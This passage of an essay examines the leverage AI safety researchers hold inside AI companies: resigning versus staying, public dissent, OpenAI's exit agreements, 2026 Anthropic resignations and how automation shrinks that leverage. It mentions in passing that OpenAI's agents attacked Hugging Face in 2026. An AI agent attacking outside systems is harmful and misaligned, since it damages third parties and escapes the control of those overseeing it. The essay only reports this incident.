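They also disagreed, though less seriously, about computing power. In a company of 1,000 researchers, ten might expect to get 1% of it. A defender of the 3% figure thought the ten could get more by choosing obviously reasonable projects. Shah put their share nearer 0.3%, because the company would already be doing these projects if it considered them valuable, but he thought the ten could do useful research even with that.

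OpenAI's recent history partly supports Shah's view, since executives reportedly put speed first when two employees warned them about poor monitoring during tests. The ten people Shlegeris describes might have built a monitor themselves instead of asking for one, but they would probably still have needed permission to connect it to the tests.

### Whether those who left could have stayed

One reader asked Shlegeris whether his argument meant that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. He answered that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person adds less. In his experience, most people who had left AI companies over safety did so mainly because they found their workplaces very unpleasant and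 thought they could do better research elsewhere, rather than to protest.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, thought only one or two people had quit a leading company in protest at its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a viable option. Another commenter counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A third thought staying was viable for anyone willing to tolerate a potentially unpleasant workplace and focus on implementing safety measures.

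They were partly disagreeing about what "viable" means. Rosie Campbell saw no other job at OpenAI that suited her research, and Jan Leike's team didn't have enough compute. Staying on those terms achieves little for someone who wants to do a particular kind of research, though someone content to build monitoring tools that need few resources might reasonably keep the same job. An unpleasant workplace can also wear employees down, and worn-down employees tend to speak up less.

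### Speaking publicly while employed

Some employees stay and criticise in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed his employer was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

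People who want more employees to dissent publicly argue that silence misleads the public. If a researcher cheerfully explains a safety technique on a podcast without mentioning that they want the AI race to stop, listeners may conclude that experts have the risks under control. Companies also use their safety research to justify building dangerous systems, so the researchers lend them credibility even if they don't mean to. On this view, a researcher whose employer forbids even a passing remark should probably leave and say why.

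Others think this gives up too much for too little. A company probably won't fire anyone over one blunt remark, but it may stop approving interviews, and then the researcher can't explain any of the risks to the public. Interviews are also a small part of most researchers' work. The press officer who objects to a remark has little to do with the engineers who decide whether to adopt a safer training method, so a researcher who annoys the press officer can still persuade the engineers.

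A researcher could try a brief, friendly remark first and, if the press office objects, ask senior managers whether they really want to forbid it. The managers might overrule the press office. If they don't, the researcher has learned something useful about the company.

Hubinger could be this candid at a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely shared his worries, so his example does not show that such candour is safe everywhere. Criticising a particular launch or contract is riskier for an employee than saying that AI in general is dangerous. OpenAI also tolerated strong public criticism from Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang until it dismissed them, for what it said were other reasons.

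### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly. The company's exit agreement would have barred him from ever criticising it. He refused to sign, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Within about a week, Sam Altman had apologised and OpenAI had told former employees that it would not take back shares they had already earned. The company had also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

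Kokotajlo could hardly have done this by staying, because OpenAI presented the agreement only to people who were leaving. His refusal gave the story a named person who had been willing to lose a fortune. But he can't take all the credit, because Piper also obtained company documents, Leike and Ilya Sutskever had resigned days before her article, and many journalists were already asking why people were leaving OpenAI.

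The change also had little to do with how OpenAI builds or releases its models. It made it easier for former employees to speak, which probably helped the open letter on whistleblowing that followed in June. Kokotajlo later started a group that forecasts the development of AI.

### The 2026 resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not just from AI, and that he felt called to writing and wanted to study poetry, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He didn't specify the pressures he had felt at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026). Managers can't easily act on a complaint that vague, and his letter isn't known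 to have changed anything at the company.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Less than two months later, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. It isn't clear whether Benton is on that team, but his move suggests a compromise between staying and leaving. As an evaluator, a former employee may be able to examine the company's models without depending on it for a salary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which excludes former employees who still own shares.

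Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and METR had published its investigation. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

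Coxon had very little leverage as an employee. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* described him as one of hundreds of similar people at AI companies. He wasn't known for being outspoken about safety. If he had privately threatened to quit unless Anthropic slowed down, the company would probably have let him leave.

Coxon had influence because he told the public what researchers were already saying to one another. Giving up money made him more believable, as it had Kokotajlo. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of promoting the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners.

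Four days after he resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. But several of the changes that followed had begun earlier or had other plausible causes.

| After Coxon resigned | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Amodei called for slower progress | Anthropic made a similar call in June, and Amodei signed the July petition |
| Altman agreed | In July he said developers might have to slow down voluntarily |
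| OpenAI delayed its stock market listing to 2027, citing safety | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic gave METR employee-like access | METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year |

The earlier statements come from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. His plan was long and detailed, so he had probably been working on it before Coxon resigned.

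Coxon can more plausibly take credit for the public attention. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* partly attributed the spread of anxiety about AI to his resignation, and WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties responded to his posts. He may also have hastened Amodei's announcement. But Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable, and AI safety groups with large followings quickly spread his warning. The same posts might have drawn far less attention in February.

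It is harder to say whether anything slowed down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that leading companies could slow their own progress at any time, but that competition, profits and President Trump's opposition were obstacles to a joint effort. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is a more concrete change. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR's six-person team, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so it seems to have conceded something, though nobody has shown that it did so because of Coxon.

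### How much of the work AI already does

Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon all left companies that still depended on large numbers of people, but that is changing. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer was producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. By August, AI agents were putting in about three times as many working days as OpenAI's research staff.

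These figures measure code and working time, not the share of research that AI does. Claude could write 80% of the code while people still choose every experiment and decide what the results mean. An engineer who produces eight times as much code isn't necessarily easier to replace. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. By September, though, Amodei thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation.

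The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo started, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. All its contributors agreed, though before the update even the one who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The new forecast relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. A forecast that changed this much in one update could change again, but employees could lose leverage well before AI can replace the best researchers.

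### What automation does to a threat to resign

In the worked example, a critic who was 80% likely to leave won the argument if the company had no time to train a successor. Suppose that, with automation, the company would lose only 10 instead of 30 if the critic left. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it refuses.

| Loss if the critic leaves | Expected loss from refusing, at 80% | Loss from conceding | Less costly choice |
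|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 20 | Concede |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | Refuse |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | Refuse |

The critic loses this argument once the departure cost falls below 25, so automation has to replace only about a sixth of what made the critic valuable. At a departure cost of 10, the critic would lose even if they were certain to resign if refused. They could still win a request that cost the company 5, which is the sort of request Shlegeris had in mind.

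The company also has less reason to reassign the critic first. In the earlier example, a handover cost 12 and reduced the loss from a departure to 5. When that loss is only 10 without a handover, a handover saves an expected 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it's worthwhile only if it costs less than 4. Automation might therefore lead to fewer awkward reassignments and more plain refusals. But AI could also make handovers cheaper, for instance by documenting the critic's work.

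At the same time, a company might lose more by conceding. If AI doubles the speed of research, a three-month delay means twice as much lost progress, and a company whose rivals don't wait falls further behind. The loss from conceding could then rise well above 20.

Computing power also becomes more important to a safety team once AI agents do most of the work, because the team's compute budget then largely determines how much it can get done. Ten researchers with plenty of compute might do what once took a hundred. Executives who refuse a team compute, as OpenAI's did with the Superalignment team, would then also deprive it of most of its labour.

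Job candidates may lose influence along with employees. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claimed that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He has an obvious motive for telling this story, but the mechanism is believable. It works only while companies are competing to hire people.

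All this gives employees a reason to object sooner. If automation is likely to halve their influence within a year, it makes much less sense to save that influence for a later decision, as people in the effectiveness trap do.

### Why some employees may keep their leverage

Automation could make a few people more valuable to the company. If one researcher directs agents that do the work of a hundred people, the company may lose far more when she leaves. Suppose it would lose 60 units if she left and 20 if it conceded to her. A 50% chance of her leaving is then an expected loss of 30, which is more than the company would lose by conceding.

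But executives choose who gets such a job. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay suggested that AI might let a company build its most advanced systems with a tiny, trusted group, and that its leaders might prefer this if they feared leaks. They would be unlikely to pick known dissenters. An employee who changed her mind after joining might have enormous leverage but no sympathetic colleagues left to back her up.

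People who check the work could also become harder to do without. Suppose a team used to write 100 code changes a week, and people reviewed all of them. If the team now writes 800, the same reviewers, working at the same speed, can check only one in eight. The company has to wait for them, hire more reviewers, let AI do some of the checking or accept more unchecked work. Reviewers gain leverage only if the company chooses to wait or can't hire more people who are good enough.

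That depends largely on whether someone requires a human check. If a law or an agreement with outside evaluators required a qualified person to examine a model before release, the company couldn't replace that person with another model. But it could still pick a more agreeable person, as Morton Thiokol did when Allan McDonald refused to sign.

Knowledge that outsiders want may keep its value longest, because that value doesn't depend on how much the company needs the employee. A regulator or evaluator may want to know which test results worried the staff, who saw them and what happened next. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. While that gap exists, an employee who knows where to look can help regulators and evaluators, even if AI could do the rest of her job.

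Confidentiality agreements limit what she can pass on, and her knowledge goes out of date once she leaves. METR's team may also need her less as it becomes more familiar with Anthropic, though it has no access to the designs of the models. If automation leads companies to employ far fewer researchers, fewer people would see the evidence for themselves and be able to resign and describe it.
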